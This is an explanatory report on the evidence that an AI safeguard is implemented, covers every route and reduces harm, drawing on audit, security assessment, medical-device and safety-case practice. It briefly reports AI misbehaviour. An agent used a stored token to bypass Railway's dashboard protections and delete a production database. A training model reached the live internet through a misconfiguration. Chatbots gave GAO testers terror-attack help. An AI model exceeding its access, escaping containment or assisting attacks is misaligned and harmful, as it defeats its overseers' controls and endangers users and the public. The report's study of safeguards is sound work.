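# From Known Risk to Working Safeguard: What Shows That an AI Safeguard Was Applied

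## What separates a known risk from a working safeguard?

An AI safeguard is a measure that an organisation has applied to a specific AI system to make a particular harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons and a rule that a person must approve a payment before the system sends it. Auditors call such a measure a control, and this report uses the two words interchangeably. A mitigation is an action that someone has proposed to reduce a harm, whether or not anyone has carried it out. Companies, standards bodies and governments have published long lists of AI risks and mitigations, and a reader can easily assume that someone has dealt with a risk because a mitigation is listed beside it.

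A statement such as "we have addressed this risk" can mean any of five things: someone identified the risk, someone proposed a measure against it, the organisation put the measure in place, the measure operates where the risk arises, or the measure changes the system's behaviour enough to matter. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false.

In an invented example, a company runs an AI support agent that answers customers' requests and can act on the company's databases, including by deleting customer records. The company's risk register, its running list of risks, includes wrongful deletion and gives human confirmation as the proposed measure. The agent can delete a record by two routes. In the web application, a staff member must approve the deletion on screen before it happens. Through the programming interface, which lets software send commands directly,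 the deletion runs at once without confirmation.

### The five claims

A risk counts as identified once someone has recognised and recorded that the system could cause a particular harm in particular circumstances. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry too vague to analyse. They ask instead for a scenario with a cause, the conditions that allow it, the assets it affects and the result. For the support agent, "AI errors" would be too vague, but "The agent confuses two customers with the same name and deletes the wrong account" would be specific enough. A dated register entry in those words is good evidence that the company knew about the risk, but not that anyone knew what to do about it, because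 people often record risks before they have a solution.

A proposal exists when someone has named a specific action to address the risk, and a design note or work ticket is enough to show it. The company also has a proposal. But writing "require human confirmation before deletion" takes a minute, while building that step requires engineers, a budget and a place in the release schedule, any of which may turn out to be unavailable.

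To find out whether the measure is in place, one has to examine the running system. One can check the live product's configuration or the release record, or try deleting a dummy record. A ticket marked "done" is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone believed the work was finished. The confirmation box appears in the web application, so the company can truthfully say that it has put human confirmation in place. A listener who does not know about the programming interface will take this to mean that every deletion requires confirmation.

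To show that the safeguard operates wherever the risk arises, the company needs an inventory of every way the agent can delete a record, and logs that match each deletion to an approval. The company's claim fails here because it leaves out coverage, which is the share of the uses, environments and model versions carrying a risk in which the safeguard is active. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 deletions a month, 300 through the web application, where the safeguard is active, and 700 through the programming interface, where it is not. Coverage is then 50% of routes but 30% of deletions, so a coverage figure means little unless readers know what it is a share of. Coverage can also fall when nobody has changed the safeguard, for instance when the company releases a mobile application or gives the agent a new tool. Even where a safeguard is in place on paper, it may not operate in practice. Accountants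 and security assessors therefore ask separately whether a safeguard would meet its aim if it worked as described (design effectiveness) and whether it did work that way throughout a stated period (operating effectiveness).

Even if the company closed the gap, wrongful deletions might not fall. A staff member who sees forty confirmation boxes a day may approve all forty without reading them. Every deletion would then have a matching approval in the logs, but customers would keep losing records at the old rate. The international standard on risk management, ISO 31000, allows for this in its definition of a control. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition, a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", along with a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. To show an effect, the company needs a comparison.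 It could plant deletion requests that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers stop, or compare wrongful deletions with and without the step. It should decide beforehand how large a reduction would be enough. If reviewers stopped 90% of wrongful deletions in the web application, and wrongful deletions were spread across the two routes in proportion to traffic, the safeguard as it stands would prevent 27% of them overall (0.9 × 0.3).

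The company has identified the risk, proposed a measure, and put it in place on one of two routes. Nobody has tested whether the measure changes anything on that route, and it does not operate on the other, which most deletions go through.

Railway, a real company that hosts software and databases for other firms, had much the same gap in April 2026. Customers who deleted a storage volume from its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported deleting the wrong volume through the programming interface on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard and quoted documentation that warned of permanent deletion, so Railway's staff knew that the safeguard did not cover the programming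 interface.

Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made directly through its interface only after an AI agent had used the same command on another production database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found an access token stored on the customer's machine and called the interface directly, bypassing the protections Railway had built for people using the dashboard. Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, reports that the window now covers interface deletions too. This is decent evidence that the measure is in place there, though it comes from the company itself and contains no test results.

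The token was a separate failure. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but this customer's token gave access to the whole account, so the project limit was never in force. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest option produced a broader token than the work required.

Losses along the way add up quickly. Suppose a company identifies 100 risks and 80% of them survive each of the four steps from one claim to the next. Then 80 risks get a proposed measure, 64 get a measure that is in place, about 51 have it operating where the risk arises, and about 41 end with a safeguard that changes behaviour enough to matter:

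0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096

The 80% is an invented figure, and the calculation simplifies by treating each step as either a success or a failure, although coverage, for example, comes in degrees. Each rate is a share of the risks that got through the step before, so the calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. To finish with 90 effective safeguards out of 100, the company would need a success rate of about 97.4% at every step. Three steps at 95% and one at 50% give about 43%, close to the result of four steps at 80%. A manager who saw only the total could not tell whether the company had one weak step or four mediocre ones.

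### Registers, taxonomies and catalogues

Most risk management paperwork concerns the early claims. A risk register is the document where an organisation tracks the risks it has found. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Register* gives two definitions. The broad one is "a repository of risk information". The other is a central record of current risks, both those the organisation has accepted and those it has a planned path to mitigate. Under the second definition, a risk listed with a remedy is still an open item.

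The template in Quinn and colleagues was written for cybersecurity but is easy to apply to AI. It has fields for the risk's description, likelihood, impact, owner and status, and for the response's type, cost and description. The sample responses are instructions, such as to implement a certain piece of inventory software, and only the status field has room to record whether anyone followed them. Someone at the invented company might well enter "complete" there, which would be true of the web application, but nothing in the template would prompt them to record that a second route exists.

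Quinn and colleagues tell practitioners to consider both existing and planned controls when they estimate likelihood and impact. This is sensible for budgeting, but it can mislead even a careful reader, because a risk may already have a lower score due to a safeguard that nobody has built. For each system, US federal agencies also keep a plan of action and milestones, which lists planned tasks, the resources they need and scheduled completion dates, including for work that an agency cannot do immediately. Reading this plan alongside the register helps show which safeguards exist and which are only planned.

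A risk taxonomy is more general than a register. It sorts the kinds of harm that AI systems can cause, without describing any one company's system. *The Unified Control Framework*, by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) of the AI governance vendor Credo AI, contains a taxonomy of 15 types of risk and about 50 scenarios. It divides "harmful content", for example, into toxic content, obscene and sexually abusive content, and dangerous or violent content. The paper also includes a catalogue of mitigations, with 42 controls, and maps each scenario to the controls that generally reduce it.

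Eisenberg and colleagues matched risks to controls without considering any particular use of AI. They assume that each control has more than a negligible effect, but that the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. A company that looks up its risk and copies the matching control therefore has only a proposed safeguard. They want each control broken into concrete tasks that an auditor could check, with the completed tasks as evidence of implementation. For their sample control, on access to AI systems, the evidence includes a written access policy, configuration files and audit logs. The policy shows what the organisation intended, the configuration files show that a restriction exists, and the logs can show that it is operating, but none of these would show that misuse fell.

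Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland compiled a much larger catalogue than Credo AI's library of 42 controls. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". They included actions because a document proposed them, although the definition, taken literally, would require proof of an effect. They state that they did not evaluate effectiveness, and that how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect how widely organisations have adopted it. An earlier summary of the same scan, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), describes the mitigations as ones that organisations "could implement".

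The sources are government and academic reports, guidance on standards, and a proposed law, California's Senate Bill 1047, which supplied ten of the entries. The largest contributor, a NIST profile for generative AI, supplied 203. None of these sources is a record of what any company did to any system. Several entries are hard to picture as safeguards, including "avoiding hype" and "testimonies to policymakers", which are among the 16 that the researchers could not classify.

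Even as a list of proposals, the catalogue has gaps. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly tie their mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly, and four do not. A measure with no stated risk is hard to test because nobody has said which harm it should reduce. The labels are also loose. The researchers filed 125 entries under "risk management", from formal hazard analysis to updated checks on suppliers, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that organisations may do nearly anything that identifies, evaluates or mitigates a risk and believe, or claim, that they are managing risk. The invented company could have claimed to be managing risk when it wrote its register entry, before an engineer had started on the confirmation box.

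### Residual risk and accepted risk

No safeguard removes a risk entirely, and some risks do not justify a safeguard. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in force. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* collects several official definitions, and the strictest covers the risk left after responses "have been documented and performed". Under that definition, if the company subtracts the expected benefit of a confirmation step it has not yet built, the result is a forecast rather than a residual risk. Quinn and colleagues call the level an organisation hopes to reach target residual risk. A register that lists this target separately from the present figure is much less likely to confuse readers.

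Quinn and colleagues describe four ways an organisation can respond to a risk it has found: mitigate it, transfer part of the consequences to someone else, avoid it, or accept it. The company could mitigate the risk of deletions through the programming interface by adding the confirmation step there. It could avoid the risk by removing the agent's power to delete records by that route. Insurance would transfer some of the financial loss, though the customer's records would still be gone. The company might also accept the risk, perhaps because it keeps hourly backups and can restore a record in minutes.

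Accepting a risk can be a sound decision. Quinn and colleagues require that the risk lie within the organisation's tolerance, which is the level of risk its leaders have said they will bear, and that the organisation keep monitoring the risk after accepting it, because conditions change. If the agent's traffic doubled or the backups began to fail, the company would have to decide again.

NIST's guidance for AI follows the same pattern. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "manage", reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, is that responses to high-priority risks "are developed, planned, and documented". The permitted responses include accepting the risk, so an organisation could fully meet that outcome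 without any safeguard in force. The accompanying suggestions, summarised in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), include marking which residual risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated, and documenting its procedures for accepting risk.

A useful record of acceptance would state who made the decision, the estimate of harm they relied on, the routes and versions it covers, and the date or event that reopens the question. The invented company has no such record for its programming interface. Nobody there weighed the backups against the burden of a second confirmation step and decided against adding one. The engineers built the box for the web application, somebody closed the ticket, and the register entry changed to "complete".

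## How do accounting, security and engineering check that a safeguard works?

Accountants, security assessors and engineers had to decide what counts as proof that a safeguard works long before anyone built an AI support agent. A financial auditor would treat the register entry marked "complete" as a claim to test, and would have fairly detailed rules for testing it.

### Financial audit

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers internal control over financial reporting, which is the set of procedures a company relies on to keep its accounts accurate. For example, a company might require a second employee to approve any payment above $10,000.

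The auditor tests design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. The payment rule would fail on design if an employee could split a $30,000 payment into four smaller ones, because even a diligent approver would never see the smaller payments. The test of operation also covers whether the person performing the control has the necessary authority and competence. A well-designed payment rule would still fail this test if the approver were a trainee with no power to refuse. Under AS 2201, a missing control is a deficiency in design. An auditor would class the support agent's programming interface this way because it had no confirmation step whose operation could be tested.

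Auditors often begin with a walkthrough. They pick one transaction and follow it from its origin through the company's systems until it appears in the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step they ask employees what the procedures require. The PCAOB recommends asking about more than the chosen transaction, so that the auditor learns what other types of transactions go through the same process. In the support agent's case, an auditor who followed one deletion through the web application would find a confirmation box that worked, and would learn about the programming interface only by asking how else the agent can delete a record.

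AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the manager whether she approves large payments.
- Observation: the auditor watches her approve some.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the signed approvals.
- Re-performance: the auditor takes a batch of payments, works out independently which ones needed approval and which deserved it, and compares the answers with what the manager did.

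Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. The manager may lie, but even an honest manager can give a wrong answer, because people tend to describe the written procedure and may not know about the exceptions. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is present, and staff are likely to be more careful then. A signature shows that someone signed, but not that they checked what they were signing. Only re-performance is likely to expose a manager who approves everything, because it would show that some of her approvals were wrong. The PCAOB makes one narrow exception for controls that the auditor has already tested earlier in the year. If the risk of a change since then is low, inquiry alone may be enough to cover the remaining months.

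An auditor also needs to test a control directly, because accounts without errors don't show that it works. Similarly, a month without wrongful deletions would not show that the confirmation box was effective, since the agent may have made no mistakes that month. Finding errors can be evidence against a control, and an auditor who finds some may have to reassess the controls that failed to stop them. The PCAOB notes that concluding a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding it is working, although an occasional lapse does not automatically make a control ineffective.

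Auditors test a company's controls, but they must also check the important figures in the accounts directly, however good the controls appear. This gives them evidence of the harm itself, which is a misstatement in the accounts. They can also fail the controls before any harm occurs. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement large enough to matter, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on its controls even if every figure is right.

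### Reports on service providers

A company that hands its payroll or data storage to an outside provider also depends on that provider's controls. A provider with thousands of customers cannot host auditors from each of them, so it commissions a single report that they can all read. The best-known format for technology companies is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed. It covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

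SOC 2 reports come in two types. According to the audit firm Schellman, a Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether controls are suitably designed and in place on a specified date, without testing how they operate over time. Companies often use one as a step toward a Type 2 report, which includes that testing. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by outside witnesses Blanco and Best on the U.S. Department of Labor's website, says a Type 2 report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively "throughout the specified period" and describes the tests and their results.

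Suppose the support agent's company obtained a Type 1 report dated 30 June, and on 1 July its engineers switched off the confirmation box because it was slowing a product launch. The report would still be accurate. For a Type 2 report covering July to December, the auditor would sample deletions from across those six months and look for an approval for each one, and so would have a good chance of catching the change. The PCAOB states that a report without tests of the controls provides no evidence that they operated effectively.

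A Type 2 report has limits too. The auditor judges the controls against the provider's own service commitments and system requirements, so a provider that promises little has less to prove. Blanco and Best note in their appendix that the provider may also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description of its system, which accountants call the "carve-out" method. A company that builds its product on another firm's AI model could therefore hold a clean report that does not examine the model. Some controls also work only if the customer takes certain measures. For example, Railway's project-limited access tokens protected only the customers who chose them. An auditor who relies on a provider's report has to check whether the customer is applying the measures that the provider assumed it would.

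### Security assessments

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) contains the US government's procedures for assessing security and privacy controls. In its glossary, NIST defines a control assessment as finding out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". An assessor has to address all three, which correspond closely to the last three of the five claims.

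The "desired outcome" means only that the system meets its security or privacy requirements, so whoever writes those requirements decides how much the assessment can prove. A reviewer who clicks through forty approval boxes without reading them satisfies a requirement that a person approve every deletion, but may not satisfy a requirement that wrongful deletions stay below one in 10,000.

*800-53a*, an unofficial set of notes on the publication, describes three methods of assessment: examining documents, mechanisms and activities; interviewing people; and testing. NIST defines testing as exercising the thing under assessment in specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior". For the confirmation box, an assessor might examine the code and settings, interview the staff who approve deletions, and then submit a dummy deletion by each route. The methods have no fixed ranking,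 unlike those in AS 2201. Assessors choose which to use, have to justify the choice, and decide how deep and how broad each check should be.

Assessors record a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" for each part of a control, instead of one verdict on the whole. For the support agent, the web application and the programming interface would get separate findings if the control mentioned both. When the system changes, assessors recheck the controls that the change may have affected.

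Security assessors also plan for an opponent. In a penetration test, they act as an attacker with a stated amount of knowledge, time and resources, and try to get past the safeguards. The result partly measures how much effort this takes, because even when two safeguards both fail, one that held for three weeks offers much more protection than one that held for ten minutes.

The summary of SP 800-53A, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, warns that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* likewise lists repairs among the outcomes of the assessment step, so an agency that files a list of deficiencies but repairs none of them has not completed the step.

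### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, makes this distinction most plainly. The current edition, from 2019, requires manufacturers to verify that they have implemented each risk control measure, separately verify that it is effective, and record the results of both checks.

For example, a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein may sound an alarm if it detects an air bubble in the tube. To verify implementation, the manufacturer could check that pumps coming off the production line contain the sensor and the right software version. That check would not show whether the alarm protects anyone. To verify effectiveness, the manufacturer could inject bubbles of known sizes to see which ones set off the alarm, then test in a realistic ward whether nurses hear it and respond in time.

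The manufacturer must also consider whether the measure creates new risks. For example, nurses may learn to silence an alarm that goes off constantly. ISO 14971 gives priority to making the device inherently safer, then to protective measures such as alarms, and only then to warnings and training, which depend most on people paying attention. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information from production and use, and reopen its analysis if experience contradicts it. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer must set those criteria itself.

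### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors and assessors rarely check every use of a control. They take a sample, commonly of about 25 uses for a control that runs many times a day. Even if all 25 pass, that is far from enough to show that the control always works.

Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

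(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A control that failed 11.3% of the time would still pass 25 trials in a row about once in every 20 attempts. A clean sample of 25 therefore makes failure rates above 11.3% hard to believe, but it doesn't suggest that the true rate is close to that bound. It is equally compatible with a control that never fails. For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

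With 58 passes and one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.8%, and it would take 93 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 5%. An auditor who dismisses a failure as a one-off and leaves it out of the count is therefore claiming more than the sample supports.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one result does not affect another. If one careful reviewer gave all 59 approvals on a quiet afternoon, and other reviewers, or the same reviewer on a busy day, did worse, the trials would not meet that assumption. The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws the trials at random from all the cases the conclusion is meant to cover, and can recognise a failure. If all 59 deletions came from the web application, the auditor would learn nothing about the 700 a month that go through the programming interface.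 Even within the web application, a 5% failure rate would mean 15 bad cases among 300 deletions a month.

Sampling is impractical for rare disasters. To show by sampling that fewer than one flight in a million has a fatal failure, an airline would need about three million flights without one. Engineers who guard against such disasters need another way to justify their confidence.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

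One way to check a safeguard is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the risk of a fuel fire in this compartment is acceptably low", and breaks it into smaller ones: fuel cannot leak into the compartment, nothing in it is hot enough to ignite fuel, and the crew could put out a fire if one started. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result, an inspection or a calculation. A reader can then look for weak points. For example, if the only evidence that fuel cannot leak is a drawing made before the pipes were modified, the drawing may not show the current pipes, which weakens the argument that the fire risk is low.

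Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The Ministry of Defence also required them for military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a surveillance plane the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969.

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to lead an independent inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009), concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct in a compartment near the root of the right wing. The danger had existed for decades, since engineers added equipment and in-flight refuelling to an aircraft whose layout already put fuel and hot ducts close together.

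BAE Systems and the ministry's own project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It included an entry for fire in the compartment where the fire probably started. But when BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The project team then rated the fire hazard as "tolerable", on a basis he considered wholly inadequate. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

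Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In his account, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became essentially a paperwork exercise to document what they already believed. AS 2201 rules out the same inference, from an absence of errors to a working control. The flying record was also poor evidence of safety because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a wake-up call.

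He still recommended keeping safety cases, under the name "risk cases", but wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, proportionate to the risk and written in-house by people who knew the aircraft. This is a reasonable defence of the method, because a safety case is supposed to have evidence behind every claim. An independent adviser who had read the reports could have seen that a case with most of its hazards open or unclassified did not meet that standard.

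Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, saw a deeper problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She also noted that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, took a more favourable view in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). He recommended that reviewers actively search for "defeaters", or reasons a claim in the argument might be false. This would address much of Leveson's worry about bias if the reviewers are independent and have enough time, but it does not address the lack of evidence that safety cases work.

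### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to AI with little change. An auditor can walk through every route by which an AI agent deletes a record, refuse to rely on an engineer's word, and ask for six months of logs instead of a screenshot from one day. Re-performance, the strongest evidence in AS 2201, often takes less work when software operates the control than when people do, because a script can submit thousands of dummy requests overnight. AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, and any developer whose model has not yet caused an accident could make the "safe anyway" mistake.

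Frequent updates are harder to deal with. The PCAOB lets auditors carry forward last year's test of a fully automated control, a practice called benchmarking, if they verify that the control has not changed and that the company has effective procedures for managing changes to its programs. This suits stable software, but a company that updates its AI model every week will go through 26 versions in a six-month SOC 2 period. An auditor who samples 25 cases will therefore test fewer than one per version on average. Testing each version 59 times would take 1,534 trials. A script could run them easily, but having a person judge each result would soon become expensive.

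A control can also stop working when nobody has changed it. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts and fails once negative ones appear. Similarly, a filter tested only on English text may fail when customers start writing in Polish.

Benchmarking also relies on ordinary software doing the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same conditions. The support agent's confirmation box is ordinary software, so an auditor could benchmark it. But a language model may refuse a dangerous request on Monday and comply with the identical request on Tuesday, so a single successful test leaves the bound near the value in the table's top row. Repeating the request 59 times would tighten the bound, but only for that request.

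Attackers make this worse because they choose their requests and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 59 clean trials cannot rule out that failure rate. A penetration test is a better model for this situation than an auditor's random sample.

The other difficulty is deciding what to count. An accounting error has a size in dollars, and an injury from a medical device is usually recognisable as an injury, even if people argue about its cause. Some AI harms are nearly as clear, and the company could agree with its customers on which deletions were wrongful. But if two reviewers checked the same 1,000 chatbot answers for manipulative advice, one could find 10 failures and the other 50. The failure rate would be 1% or 5% depending on the reviewer, and a company that picks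 its definition of failure after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the lower rate. More trials would reduce the statistical uncertainty in each reviewer's rate but would not resolve the disagreement between them.

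## How can a developer show that a safeguard changed what an AI system does?

Suppose the company with the support agent has agreed with its customers on what counts as a wrongful deletion, and wants to show that its confirmation step prevents such deletions. The table ranks five kinds of evidence it could offer, from weakest to strongest. The ranking starts with the second of the five claims because a register entry is enough to support the first.

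| Evidence | In the support agent's case | Furthest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A rule in the staff handbook that a person must confirm every deletion | Someone proposed a measure |
| Configuration record tied to a model version | Settings that show the step switched on for the version now serving customers | The measure is in place |
| Logs of the safeguard acting | Deletions held, approved and refused, with times | The measure operates on the routes the logs cover |
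| Test with the safeguard on | Planted wrong deletions, and a count of those that got through | The measure operates, and fails at a known rate |
| Same tasks with the safeguard on and off | Wrongful deletions in each condition | The measure changed behaviour, and by how much |

A developer can require a safeguard before all of its systems have it. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work on its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of cyber capability. Some training and evaluation met the requirement, but a significant number of workloads did not, and OpenAI kept those paused until it could move them to better-protected environments. Pausing them was a sound way to handle the gap, but someone who read only the policy could not have known how much of the work already had the safeguards.

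A configuration record closes that gap for one system at one time. It needs a version number because, if a company replaces its model in March, a record from February is evidence about the old model.

A developer can use logs to show that a safeguard operated. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got through a network misconfiguration to the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is good evidence that both the monitor and the on-call arrangement worked on that occasion. But a log of alerts doesn't include incidents the monitor missed. If it lists ten alerts, there may have been ten incidents or a hundred, and the developer needs some other record of what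 the model did to find out which.

A test with the safeguard on avoids this problem because the testers know what they planted. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested four widely used chatbots and found that all four had safeguards that acted but did not hold, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The GAO acknowledged that its results applied only at the time of testing, that it had run too few trials to draw statistical conclusions, and that the results could not show which chatbot was safer. It ran four tests, one per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

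Four tests can show that safeguards can fail, but they give little evidence of how often, and none of how much worse the chatbots would have been without safeguards. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

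### Running the same tasks twice

To measure the effect of the confirmation step, the company's engineers could write 1,000 realistic customer requests and note in advance which record, if any, the agent should delete for each. They would then run all the requests on a copy of the database, once with the step off and once with it on. They would keep the model version, instructions and tools the same, and the staff who review deletions would work at their usual pace.

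Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 40 records with the step off and 10 with it on. The rate falls from 4% to 1%, a drop of 3 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, so the company also needs the uncertainty in the drop. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.00695, or about 0.7 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. Zero is well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole drop. But if the company had decided beforehand to keep the step only if it prevented at least 2 wrongful deletions per 100 tasks, this test would have fallen slightly short of showing that it did, because the interval includes smaller effects.

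The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of tasks. With 100 tasks in each run, the same percentages would mean 4 wrongful deletions without the step and 1 with it. The interval would then run from a rise of 1.3 points to a fall of 7.3, so the company could not rule out that the step had no effect.

Because both runs use the same tasks, the engineers can get a slightly more precise estimate by comparing the runs task by task. Suppose 8 tasks go wrong in both runs, 32 only with the step off, and 2 only with it on. The totals are still 40 and 10, but tasks with the same outcome in both runs no longer add noise, so the interval narrows to about 1.9 to 4.1 points.

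### From the test to the whole product

In the test, the step cut wrongful deletions by 75%. The company could put that figure in a brochure, and it would mislead customers if the step covered only part of the product. Suppose the engineers have added confirmation to some of the software that uses the programming interface, so that it now covers 60% of deletions, and suppose the other 40% are equally risky. The overall rate of wrongful deletions is then:

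0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%

The overall rate has fallen from 4% to 2.2%, a 45% cut. The uncertainty shrinks in proportion, so the overall drop of 1.8 percentage points has an interval of about 1.0 to 2.6.

The engineers can also use this calculation to compare further improvements. If they made the confirmation step perfect but left its coverage at 60%, the overall rate would fall to 1.6%. Extending the existing step to 80% of deletions would give the same rate, and may well be easier than getting tired reviewers to make no mistakes.

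The assumption of equal risk needs checking, because the uncovered deletions may come from automated scripts that nobody watches and may go wrong more often. If the rate without the step were 7% on the uncovered deletions and 2% on the covered ones, the overall rate would still start at 4%. A 75% cut on the covered deletions would then lower the overall rate only to 3.1%, a cut of 22.5%.

### What the safeguard costs

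The test has to count the legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks as well as the harmful ones it stops. A confirmation step that refused every deletion would prevent all wrongful deletions, but it would also make the agent useless for the job.

Suppose the agent proposes 40 wrong deletions and 960 correct ones in the run with the step on. The reviewers stop 30 of the wrong ones but also refuse 48 (5%) of the correct ones. The step therefore blocks 1.6 legitimate requests for each wrongful deletion it prevents. Most companies would accept that if a blocked request delays a customer by ten minutes and a lost record delays one by a week.

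The rarer the harm, the more correct actions a safeguard blocks for each harmful one it stops. If the agent proposed only 4 wrong deletions in 1,000 and the reviewers performed just as well, they would stop 3 of them and block about 50 correct deletions, or nearly 17 for each wrong one stopped. A safeguard against a rare harm therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, unless the harm is serious enough to justify more.

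Safeguards also use computing power and staff time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the model computation it covers. The monitoring also needs staff, who are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A developer that publishes the drop in harm without the computing power and staff time required leaves out information that a buyer or regulator needs, and that may decide whether the safeguard stays switched on.

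### How the comparison can go wrong

The comparison attributes the whole difference between the runs to the safeguard, which would be wrong if the company ran its 1,000 tasks with the step off in June, updated its model, and ran them with the step on in July. The new model might make only 20 wrongful deletions even without the step. The model update would then account for the fall from 40 to 20, and the step would have cut the rate by half instead of three quarters. Running both conditions side by side on one fixed version of the model, in random order, removes the problem.

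In its response to the GAO, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses under review on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to International Business Times UK. The result suggests that the later product does better on those requests, but it does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI also ran the test itself, without independent verification.

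Test tasks may also differ from real ones. Engineers tend to write clear test requests, whereas customers misspell names, change their minds halfway through and paste in months of old emails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a small number of staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more when it replayed a small set of those cases. This is encouraging, but the safeguards were designed with those failures in view, so new cases would be a harder test.

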